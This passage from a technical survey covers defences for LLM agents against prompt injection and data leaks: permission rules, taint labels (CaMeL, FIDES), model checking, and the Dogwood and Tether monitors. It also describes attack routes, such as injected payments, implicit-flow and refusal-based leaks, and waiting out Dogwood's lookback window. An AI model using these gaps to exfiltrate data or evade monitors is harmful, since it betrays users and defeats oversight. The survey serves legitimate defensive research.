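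A comparison by Yu and colleagues shows why the source of an argument matters. They ran Progent, which generates rules about tools and arguments from each user request, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 occurred during two requests, one to pay a bill in a named file and the other to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request contains an account number, so rules derived from the request alone couldn't specify the recipient.

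NOMOS, the paper's own system, allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account in 288 trials. It also refused the legitimate payment in the bill-file task, because that account number appeared only in the file. ToolFence's approach could allow this payment by making the file a permitted source, but the operator would then have to trust the file. In 8 of the 288 trials, the agent obeyed an injection by paying someone the user had paid before, which NOMOS's policy permits because that account is in the transaction history.

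*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates arguments into two kinds. Authority-bearing arguments, such as a recipient, an amount or a file path, determine what a call can affect. Payload arguments, such as the body of a message, carry content. TraceGrant derives a contract from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. Data found later can fill a gap the contract left open, such as the address of a project's owner, but can't add a tool or widen the set of recipients. After each call, the system also checks that the tool did what the monitor authorized. None of 949 attacks on AgentDojo or 400 on a second benchmark succeeded, and the agent still completed 77% and 83% of its tasks under attack, respectively.

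These results depend on Liao and colleagues' assumption that the permitted source fields for a recipient or an amount are authentic. An attacker who can edit the project owner's address in the shared workspace violates that assumption.

Checking the recipient also doesn't control what the message contains. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to reply to a stranger's email, and the email contains a hidden request for the salaries. The user has authorized the stranger as the recipient, so the check passes. TraceGrant leaves the confidentiality of payloads to other defences. In the effect-set model, an email to a recipient the user chose should therefore keep the effect X unless that person is allowed to see everything the session has read.

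PACE looks for secrets in the payload. Its monitor keeps a graph of where each value came from and runs two checks before every call. One looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, and the other compares the call's concrete effects with permissions derived from the user's request. The monitor recognises a protected value after certain standard re-encodings, but not after the model paraphrases it, translates it or sends it in pieces.

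Li and colleagues report that PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and three model families, and tied in 14. Their proofs don't cover the version that produced these figures. The proved version never undoes a decision to cut a dangerous path, but the tested version can restore a blocked call if the permission check approves it, and can repair a call without checking the final result again. When the researchers removed components one at a time, they found that most of the security gain came from the check on effects and permissions. Tracing paths may therefore matter less for these attacks than knowing what the user asked for.

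### Predicting and observing what a shell command does

A shell command packs a whole program into one text argument, so neither a list of recipients nor a numerical limit fits it. One approach is to work out the command's effects from its text before it runs, the subject of *Ahead-of-time analysis of shell program effects*, a paper at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. How much the text reveals varies a great deal, as three commands show for an assistant whose `reports` folder contains salary data:

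| Command | What the text reveals | May-effects |
|---|---|---|
| `grep salary reports/*.txt` | reads files in one folder | S |
| `curl "$URL"` | contacts an address that the text doesn't contain | U and X |
| `make test` | runs whatever the project's files specify | U, S and X |

An analyser needs a description of each program that a command can start, including how options change the program's behaviour. It also has to trace variables, since `$URL` might come from an earlier command or from a file. If it can't determine a value, it has to allow for every possible one. For `make test`, it would also have to analyse the project's build files, which the agent may have just edited.

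The sandbox also limits the command's effects. If the analysis shows that the effects lie within a set A, and the sandbox confines them to a set B, then they lie within A ∩ B. In a sandbox with no network and no access to sensitive files, `make test` can have neither S nor X, whatever the build files contain. It may still have U, because its output can include text that outsiders contributed to the project. The operator has to be sure of B, so the verification has to include a check of the sandbox's settings, such as OpenShell's.

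Alternatively, the monitor can observe effects as they happen, as Qin and colleagues' monitor and a system called Tether do. Observation shows exactly which files a command opened on that run, so the monitor doesn't have to record S after a harmless `grep`. The verifier can't determine in advance which effects will occur, so it still has to branch over all the possibilities.

To block egress, the monitor has to pause the program when it tries to open a connection and check the policy then, because a log entry made after an upload is too late. In the model, this replaces the single shell tool with smaller ones, such as `open_file` and `connect`, each with its own effects and guard. Policy (b) can then deny `connect` once U and S have both occurred, even within a single command. A command that has read both the payroll and a stranger's text permanently loses network access, even for connections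 that would send neither, because the monitor tracks which files the program opened but not which bytes it is about to send.

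## Taint tracking: following labels on data instead of on the session

An effect set can record that the agent has opened the payroll, but not whether the email it is about to send contains any salaries. Taint tracking, also called information-flow control, attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along when a program copies, combines or transforms the data. Before an outgoing call, the monitor checks the labels on the data it would send.

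### Labels and joins

Most systems of this kind follow a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Its labels have an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to". For example, public ⊑ secret, because a program may copy public data into a secret file but not the reverse. Any two labels also have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. Denning called this structure a lattice. If a program computes z from x and y, then z takes the join of their labels:

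label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

U and S give four labels: ∅, {U}, {S} and {U,S}. X is not a label because it describes a call, not the data. Data may flow from its label to any label that contains it. The join of two labels is their union, so a summary of a web page and the payroll is labeled {U,S}. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, combines secrecy and trust in the same way.

Labels can hold more than a yes-or-no value. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels a document with the set of people who may read it. The join of two labels is then their intersection, as in *APPA*, because only someone entitled to see every source may see the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see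 them yet, has also emailed Alex. A reply composed after reading both messages has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the monitor won't send it to Marco without approval.

An effect set is the coarsest form of taint tracking, with a single label for the whole session. Each call to a tool t joins the result's label to the session's label, which is the step from s to s ∪ add(t) in the search. The check therefore treats every outgoing message as if the agent had computed it from everything it had read so far.

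### A false alarm that labels avoid

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to display the payroll total and then send the salary survey on a certain web page to an outside consultant. An ordinary program, written before the assistant reads anything, carries out the request under policy (b), which denies email after U and S:

| Step | Effect set | Label on the value |
|---|---|---|
| `read_payroll` returns a | {S} | a has {S} |
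| `calculator` adds up a and returns b | {S} | b has {S} |
| `fetch_page` returns c | {U,S} | c has {U} |
| `send_mail` sends c to the consultant | {U,S}, so the monitor refuses | the message has {U} |

The effect-set check reports a violation, but as a warning about a leak, it is a false alarm. The email contains only the survey. The user chose the recipient and asked for the email, so nothing on the web page influenced the decision to send it.

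When each value has a label, an outgoing call is a violation if the join of the labels on its arguments and on the values that led the program to make the call contains both U and S. In this example the join is {U}, so the monitor allows the email. If the program had mixed the payroll total into the survey, the message would have been labeled {U,S} and the monitor would have blocked it. The `calculator` tool has no effects of its own, but its output takes the label of its input.

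### Why labels spread through a language model

In most agents, a language model, not a fixed program, chooses each tool call and writes its arguments. Any word in the context might influence what the model writes, and nobody can reliably tell which words did. Costa and colleagues therefore label each response with the join of the labels on every message and tool description the model received.

If the model itself had read the payroll and the web page in the example, its email and everything it wrote afterwards would have been labeled {U,S}, even if the email had copied the survey word for word. The separate labels would have merged into a session label, and the false alarm would have returned. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating data flows inside a model as an open research challenge.

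Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, looked for a finer rule. They gathered 8,119 cases in which a real program inserts a value into a prompt, and compared each value with the model's output. Three language models sorted the cases into 25 categories, such as copied, paraphrased, reduced to a yes or no, and ignored. Only 7% of the values left no trace in the output, so the cautious rule is right about most inputs, at least in programs like these.

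They also tested whether their labels help to find security flaws. Reviewers examined 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command. They judged that the value could reach the operation in 110 pairs, so assuming that it always can would be right 31.2% of the time. When the method used the labels and a second step, in which a language model traces the program's code from the output to the operation, about 70% to 74% of the flows it reported were real. The second step probably accounts for most of the gain, since only 30 of the 353 pairs had the label "ignored", the most common label that lets the method discard a value.

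The method missed between 6% and 12% of the real flows, depending on which model traced the code. That miss rate is acceptable for finding bugs but too high for a guarantee, and Xu and colleagues claim soundness only if the labels are correct. An attacker makes a guarantee harder still, because a model that ignores a harmless value may follow instructions put in its place.

### CaMeL and FIDES: hiding data from the model

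Labels stay separate if the model that calls tools never reads the data. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads any untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text and refers to results by name, for example to send an email with the contents of variable 3.

Debenedetti and colleagues built this into CaMeL in March 2025. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program like the one in the survey example. An interpreter runs the program, tracks a label for every value and checks a policy before each tool call. A hostile web page can change the values the program handles, but can't add a step. However, the model can't revise the program after seeing what a tool returned, so CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list".

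FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented two months later, keeps the usual loop in which the model picks each call after seeing earlier results. If a result's label may flow to the context's current label, the model sees the result. Otherwise FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents.
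- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, with the answer restricted to a fixed format.
- It can inspect the variable, which raises the context's label and limits later calls.

Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the latest three emails proposes a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model inspects only that answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker's email can still cause a false yes or a wrong date, but it can't make the agent do anything else. Accepting an untrusted yes or no is a small endorsement.

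FIDES enforces two main rules. It allows a call with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it, and it lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the completion rates below are useful for comparing designs but not as current scores. The middle column is for an agent that follows the rules with a single label for its context.

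| Tasks completed, no attack | No checks | One context label | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Label spread prevented the single-label agent from completing more than half of its banking tasks and most of its Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of those tasks but did worse on travel, where the rules rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o struggled to work with variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%.

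In the tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. The researchers labeled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that correct labels stop these attacks, but operators don't know in advance which fields future attacks will use.

Hiding data from the planning model also doesn't protect the quarantined one. Suppose the user wants to send the consultant a note based on the survey page and the payroll headcount. A hidden instruction on the page could make the quarantined model put individual salaries into the note. The planning model never saw the page, so the decision to send and the recipient are both trusted. A rule that checks only those two would allow the note to be sent, so the operator also has to check the label on the message body.

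### Measuring approvals instead of failures

A blocked call doesn't have to end the task, because the agent can ask a person to approve it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Prudentia must also justify inspecting a variable before doing so.

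Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that depends on it. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The results below are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One context label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
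| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The second row is close to what an effect-set monitor would achieve, although these rules are stricter than the trifecta because they restrict many actions that send nothing. Separate labels raised the share of tasks the agent finished alone by about 15 percentage points, and planning around the rules added another nine.

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. All these figures assume that people approve legitimate calls and refuse hostile ones. People often approve calls they should refuse, so the main benefit may be that users have fewer prompts to get wrong.

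Microsoft has since added labels to some of its products. The GitHub server can now mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, joins these labels into one context label and applies rules to selected GitHub tools. Once the context is both untrusted and private, the agent can't post publicly without approval, which stops the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated. This is policy (b) with an effect set. The setting doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or any other server, and the "trusted" label overstates the safety of private repositories, which may contain text copied from elsewhere. Microsoft's toolkit for building agents also supports hidden variables and a quarantined model.

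### Following dependencies in a graph

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, store the history of a session as a graph instead of attaching labels directly. Their monitor, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result, and draws an edge to every later event that may depend on it. The operator writes rules in Datalog, the language of if-then rules that Spera used for closures. The trifecta takes one line:

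Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

This rule denies any action a that sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and treat secrets the same way. FORGE enforces the rules correctly if every relevant action passes through it and the graph includes every dependency.

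Labels still spread in the graph, because FORGE makes each model response depend on every message in the model's history. The graph therefore gives the same answer as an effect set for a single agent with one long history. The graph helps when several agents work at once with separate histories, because one agent's secrets don't taint another agent's email unless a message connects them.

Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare the rules from FIDES with rules about individual actions, which check whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. They tested the benchmark's standard GPT-4o agent with a built-in defence that repeats the user's request, but without FIDES's hidden variables. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES rules, 62.5% under the rules about actions and 83.7% with no rules. Attacks succeeded in 0.6%, 0.9% and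 14.1% of runs, respectively. The FIDES rules therefore blocked much of the work because of what the model had read, when checking the target of the call was often enough to decide whether to allow it.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also carries labels from one agent to another, but a language model decides which labels a request gets, and fixed rules then act on those labels. Average attack success across four benchmarks fell from 69.3% to 12.7%. This is a large improvement but not a guarantee, because a rule can't act on a label that the model failed to assign.

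### Leaks through branches and refusals

A program can reveal a secret without copying it, for example by sending an email only if an account balance is high. This is an implicit flow. CaMeL blocks the simple version, because it labels any call made inside a branch that depends on a secret. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that a program can get around this with two variables, a trick known since the 1970s:

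1. Set `tmp` and `rich` to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, send the email.

| | High balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | `tmp` is false, label {S} | `tmp` is true, label ∅ |
| After line 3 | `rich` is true, label ∅ | `rich` is false, label ∅ |
| Line 4 | email leaves | no email |

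In both cases `rich` reveals whether the balance is high, yet it has no secret label. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it inside a secret branch. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in line 3, so the label stays at ∅. To prevent the leak, the interpreter would have to raise the label of every variable that either branch could change.

An effect set catches this trick under the stricter definition, where any egress after S is a violation, because S stays in the state whichever branch runs. But it can miss a similar leak when the monitor's record depends on the data's contents. Suppose the monitor adds S after `read_inbox` only if the inbox holds private mail, and denies email after S. The agent reads the inbox, then tries to send the word "hello". If the email arrives, the recipient learns that the inbox held no private mail. The search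 finds no violation because no email ever follows S. Adding S after every inbox read would close this gap but would also block more emails.

A refusal can carry information in the same way. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. An attacker can extract the whole secret one bit at a time by repeating the attempt with different questions.

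*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor that also records refusals. In the main example, an injected agent tries to read the password file `/etc/shadow`, is refused, and emails an outsider that the file exists. No data from the file reached the agent, so there is no labeled data to track. The monitor stores the refusal in its graph, links it to the next call, and blocks that call. In hand-built tests without a live model, it stopped this attack and two others.

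The example is weaker than it looks because the monitor refused the first call based only on the path. It would have refused even if the file didn't exist, so the email was only a guess. A refusal reveals information about a secret only if the decision depends on that secret, as it does for the inbox. The guards in an effect-set policy depend only on recorded effects, so their refusals reveal little as long as each tool's recorded effects are fixed.

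Chinaei acknowledges that the rule will block some harmless calls and may miss leaks that come several calls later. A more serious problem is that the published algorithm, followed literally, records the blocked email as a new refusal, so it also blocks the next call and every call after that.

### Non-interference compares pairs of sessions

The strongest form of confidentiality, non-interference, rules out all such leaks through anything an outsider can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be two starting situations that differ only in their secrets, and let O(d) be everything an outsider observes when the agent starts from d. The agent satisfies non-interference if

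O(d₁) = O(d₂) for every such pair.

The definition needs pairs of sessions because a single session doesn't show whether a secret made a difference. Suppose an agent opens the payroll and then emails the canteen to book lunch at noon. If it would have booked one o'clock had the director earned less, the email reveals something about the director's salary. An agent that always books noon reveals nothing about the salary but can produce exactly the same session, so no test that examines sessions one at a time can tell the two agents apart. The effect-set search and the monitor are both tests of this kind, so they can only enforce a stricter rule that prevents secrets from making a difference.

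Costa and colleagues considered such a rule for FIDES but judged it too restrictive. Much like the stricter definition of a violation, it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. They instead proved a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which means that if the sequence of operations stays the same, changing the secrets doesn't change what those operations make public. An outsider may still learn something about the secrets from which tools the agent chose to call.

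Garby and colleagues proved a form of non-interference for the whole of LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It has commands to prompt a model, fork a conversation and clear it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation, whose label covers every message sent to the model. A program can work in a fork and then discard it to keep what happened there out of the main conversation. A developer can therefore write the dual-LLM pattern as an ordinary program instead of having it built into the system.

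A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the theorem compares the probabilities of what an outsider observes instead of single outcomes. Like most results of this kind, it permits leaks through whether a program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including agents that run code written by a model. A second theorem shows that endorsement, which marks data as trusted, doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

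The proofs are written in Lean, which checks each step by computer, and they apply to the interpreter that actually calls the model. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Those successes don't by themselves contradict the theorem, because an attack can count as successful in a benchmark even when the policy permits the flow.

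### What each method needs, promises and blocks

Label tracking takes more preparation than an effect-set search, for which the operator lists each tool's effects and guards. To add a server to Microsoft's labelling gateway, someone has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that computes their labels from the arguments, and choose a policy for the tool. The agent's software must also carry the labels from one call to the next. If a server provides none of this, Microsoft suggests treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results that require a login as private, which are much the same labels an effect set would use.

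A search before deployment can show that no session can reach a violation. A label monitor checks each call during the session and blocks any that breaks its rule. It doesn't show in advance whether the rules together exclude the trifecta, or which tasks will stall.

Labels save more work when the agent can decide what to do next without reading the data. Costa and colleagues found that the agent had to read the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. In the remaining tasks, hidden variables can keep the data and its labels out of the context. When the next step depends on free text from a stranger, the model has to read it, and the labels then spread as far as an effect set would.

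An operator can also use the search to verify a monitor that hides data. `fetch_page` no longer adds U, because the page goes into a variable, and a new tool `inspect` adds U instead. `read_payroll` still adds S at once, since an injected model could attach the hidden payroll to an email by name. A quarantined query that reads the page and the payroll together needs its own effect, M for "mixed text", and sending its output is a violation. Under policy (b), the assistant can now fetch the survey, open the payroll and email the survey. However, the search also finds the leak through the quarantined model unless the policy checks the message body.

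## Model checking and machine-checked proof of agent policies

The effect-set search is a simple case of model checking. A model checker takes a finite model of a system and a property, explores every state the model can reach, and either confirms the property or returns a trace that breaks it. General model checkers can check many properties besides "no violation is reachable". People write these properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

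### The trifecta rule as a temporal formula

Let u and s be true in a state if U and S have already occurred, and let x be true if the next call has effect X. The trifecta rule is then

G ¬(u ∧ s ∧ x),

where G means "at every point in the session". The stricter definition, which forbids any egress after S, is G ¬(s ∧ x).

Both formulas are safety properties, so a finite trace is enough to prove that a session broke one. Liveness properties instead require something to happen eventually. For example, G(open → F closed) requires that whenever a ticket is open, the agent closes it at some later point (F). No unfinished session breaks this rule, because the agent could still close the ticket.

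A monitor can refuse a call but can't make the agent propose one, so it can't enforce liveness. No permission policy can guarantee liveness either if the model may propose any call or none. A verifier can still check whether the agent can close the ticket from every reachable state under the policy. This check would catch exclusions that leave an agent stuck halfway through a task.

### Full search, bounded search and proof by invariant

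A full search, such as the one over effect sets, needs a manageable number of states, but it works whether or not effects accumulate.

A bounded search covers only sessions up to a chosen length. The limit of |E| + 1 calls is valid only if effects accumulate, and the six-step leak through the notes file was longer than that limit.

The number of states is always a safe limit on trace length, because a shortest trace never visits the same state twice. The notes example has at most 32 states and seven tools. Trying every sequence of 32 calls would mean checking about 10²⁷ sequences, whereas a full search needs at most 224 guard evaluations because it examines each state only once.

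When there are too many states to list, or infinitely many, the verifier needs a proof. The usual method is to find an inductive invariant, a statement about states that meets three conditions:

- It is true in the starting state.
- If it is true in a state, it is still true after any call that the policy allows there.
- The policy allows no violation in any state where it is true.

It follows by induction that no session of any length contains a violation. For policy (c), which denies `read_payroll` after U and `fetch_page` after S, the invariant is "never both U and S":

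- The starting state ∅ contains neither effect.
- `fetch_page` adds U, but the policy allows it only if S is absent, so the new state still lacks S.
- `read_payroll` adds S, but the policy allows it only if U is absent, so the new state still lacks U.
- `send_mail` adds only X and `calculator` adds nothing, so neither can bring U and S together.
- A violation requires both U and S, so none is possible.

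The proof has one case per tool, whereas the search must examine each state. If someone adds `read_inbox` without a guard, as in policy (d), its case fails because one call leads from ∅ to {U,S}.

This proof also holds under some forms of deletion, because removing an effect can't create the pair U and S. A tool that truly erases what the agent has read therefore needs no new guard. The proof fails with the notes file, because `read_note` can bring S back into a context that already contains U.

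An invariant often has to be stronger than the property it is meant to prove. In the earlier policy, opening the payroll adds R ("email revoked") along with S, and R blocks `send_mail`. Suppose the operator wants to prove that the agent never sends an email after S is added. Induction on that claim alone fails at the state {S}, where the policy would allow an email. The agent can never reach {S}, but the claim doesn't exclude it. Adding "if S is present, so is R" to the claim completes the proof.

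### Workflow graphs

The effect-set search assumes that the agent can propose any tool next. Many agents instead run inside a workflow, a graph whose steps and possible transitions the developer has fixed. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four popular agent frameworks.

To check a temporal rule, the tool turns it into an automaton, a small machine that records how far a session has got towards breaking the rule. It then searches pairs of one workflow step and one automaton state. For the trifecta, the automaton would need only five states (∅, {U}, {S}, {U,S} and a violation state), so a 12-step workflow would have at most 60 pairs.

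The graph can remove false alarms. Suppose a workflow opens the payroll, emails the total to the head of personnel, fetches a salary survey and shows the user a comparison. An effect-set search without guards reports a leak because it allows the agent to email again after fetching the survey. The graph has no such transition, so the paired search finds no leak. If the developer adds a loop back to the start, the leak becomes possible and the paired search finds it. These results hold only if the framework, not the model, chooses the next step.

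Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural faults, such as a step with no way out. Ten workflows lacked a human approval step when the policy required one, although the researchers considered some of these cases arguable. They counted one as a false alarm and reported a precision of 0.75 for this check, which implies only three clear violations. The test demonstrates what the tool can detect, but it doesn't measure how common such faults are.

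The basic check tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. A stricter version removes all human steps and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable, much like searching a policy without `approve_mail`. For one framework, the checker recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it can miss a real approval step with a different name.

The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 steps. That time doesn't include the temporal search, which never explored more than 24 pairs in the tests. The temporal search found that a review was missing after a drafted email, a problem that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed. It treats every conditional branch as possible, which can cause false alarms, and the researchers didn't measure how many.

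### Checking a plan before it runs

An agent that writes its whole plan first, like the CaMeL agents described earlier, gives a model checker something more specific to examine. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates each plan into a finite model before any tool runs. The model records the order of calls and the source of each argument. It ignores the condition at every branch or loop and allows either outcome.

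One rule requires the recipient of a direct message to come from a trusted source. Suppose a plan reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends a message there. The model checker nuXmv rejects the plan before any tools are called and returns the steps that lead to the violation. CaMeLoT passes these steps to the planning model, which tries to write a better plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only partway through the task.

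CaMeLoT uses computation tree logic, a branching-time logic that can describe what happens on every possible path (A) or on at least one (E). Suppose a user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change a password if any look suspicious. A correct plan changes the password on some paths but not on others. The rule AF(change password) would reject this plan because it requires the change on every path. The rule

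AG(check transactions → EF(change password))

requires only that the change remain possible after the check. Nikolaou and colleagues write that a logic without branching would have been enough for their examples, but a logic of that kind can't express this rule.

A model that ignores branch conditions keeps every real path but may add paths that can never run. For example, if a plan changes the password only when 1 is greater than 2, the model still shows the change as possible. A "safe" verdict on an A rule, which covers every path, still holds for the real plan. A favourable verdict on an E rule, which needs only one suitable path, may be wrong because that path may exist only in the model.

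CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo before execution. The others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. On AgentDojo tasks without attacks, its decisions matched CaMeL's in 59 of 75 comparable cases. CaMeLoT allowed nine plans that CaMeL blocked, mostly because the decisions depended on run-time facts. It blocked seven plans that CaMeL completed. These are probably false alarms, since CaMeLoT treats sources as untrusted when their status is uncertain.

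### Quotas and changes to a policy

When a permission has a usage quota, what the policy allows later depends on which permission each call uses up. Shivakumar and colleagues show that widening a permission in such a policy can break a legitimate task, even if the policy has no deny rules.

Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete B once, and its second lets it delete A once. For each call, the monitor applies the first matching permission that has uses left, so the agent can delete A and then B. If an operator widens the first permission to cover either A or B, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B afterward. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the old policy forbade.

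A better monitor can't always avoid this. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, deleting A uses up one of them. Either choice could block the next call, because the monitor can't predict whether that call will delete B or C.

Agenra, a system by Shivakumar and colleagues, checks whether an edited policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. It looks for an inductive invariant over both policies, which is a relation between the old and new usage counters that holds at the start and after every call the old policy allows.

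Raising a quota is a simple case. The invariant is that each permission has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old one. When the old policy uses a permission, the new policy uses either the same one or an earlier one. If it uses an earlier one, the old policy had no uses of that earlier permission left, so the new policy still has at least as many after using it once.

The researchers wrote 51 policy edits to test the method. It certified all 21 that preserved every existing task and none of the 30 that broke one. But a certified edit can still be unsafe, like the raised sending quota described earlier. To guarantee safety by comparing the two policies, an operator has to check the reverse, that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused.

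Agenra also certified a real change by the app builder Dyad, which raised its free message quota from five to ten. Dyad gives back a use when a message fails and resets the quota over time. Agenra's model includes neither behavior, so the certificate covers only successful messages within a single quota period.

### Dogwood: checking the call history

Amazon's Dogwood, introduced in August 2026, evaluates temporal rules during a session. It extends the Cedar policy language with conditions on earlier calls, so an operator can forbid an upload if the agent has already copied a sensitive file to the same path. Because it is a run-time check, it examines only the current session's history.

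*Tether*, which describes a competing system from Google DeepMind, notes that Dogwood looks back only over a fixed period, at most 24 hours by default, so an agent that waits longer can upload a file it copied earlier. A verifier should model the end of that period as clearing a label.

Dogwood also keeps no labels on files, so its rules have to reconstruct where a file came from. A rule that covers a fixed number of copies misses a file that the agent copied more times than that. If the agent has three ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. One broad rule could block every file written after the agent read a sensitive file, but it would also block a copy of a public template made after that point.

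### Tether: file labels that can fall

Tether keeps a label for each file, as well as one for the session. Its state has three parts:

- T is the label on the session, which covers everything the model has read.
- P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator.
- σ gives a label to each attribute of every file and network address, such as its contents, location or size.

A label combines a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) with a trust level (Trusted or Untrusted). The monitor runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It translates what the command does into actions, of which there are eleven kinds, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows every action.

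| Action | Effect on the state |
|---|---|
| Read a file, or receive network data, into the model's context | T becomes the join of T and the data's label |
| Write to a file from the context | The file's label becomes the join of its old label and T |
| Create a file | Its contents get T; its other attributes get the join of T, the folder's label and the source files' labels |
| Copy a file, combine files, or download to a file | The destination's contents get the join of the sources' labels and the folder's label |
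| Delete a file | All its labels fall to the lowest level |
| Send data or upload a file | No change |
| Gain privileges | P becomes the new level |

No action lowers T, so the session label can only grow, like an effect set. A file's label can fall because new contents can replace old ones. Suppose `report.txt` is public, so the agent may upload it. If the agent copies the payroll over it, the file becomes Sensitive and the policy denies the upload. If the agent then copies a public template over the file, its label falls and the policy allows the upload again. The session label stays the same throughout because copying a file doesn't show its contents to the model.

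An effect-set monitor would have recorded S at the first copy. Under the stricter definition, it would then have blocked all later uploads, even of files unrelated to the payroll.

Since file labels can fall and the agent can create any number of files, neither the depth bound nor a list of all states can settle whether a policy is safe. *Tether* instead proves seven invariants of its 24-rule policy in Lean, for traces of any length:

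- If the session starts without secret data, such data never enters the model's context.
- The agent can't gain privileges after reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't change any protected file except caches, even if the task had an exception.
- Secret data never leaves the local network, and sensitive data reaches only local addresses and the application's own services.
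- Nothing reaches a blocked address.
- If the operator lists the permitted addresses, the agent can contact only those, local addresses and the application's services.

Part of the argument for the first invariant is that only reading a file and receiving network data can raise T, and the policy denies both when the data's label is Secret. If T starts at or below Sensitive, joining it with another label at or below Sensitive keeps T within that limit. Proving that secret data never reaches the model also requires showing that copies keep their Secret label.

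Lean checks the proofs that a language model writes and rejects any that are faulty. A proof about one particular policy is still possible despite Harrison and colleagues' undecidability result, which rules out only an algorithm that works for every system.

#### Attacks blocked and false alarms

The tests replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks for coding agents. They compared Tether with an open version of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model judges each command:

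| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Benign runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode with Tether's policy raised fewer false alarms but missed 37 attacks. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour doesn't show in the command.

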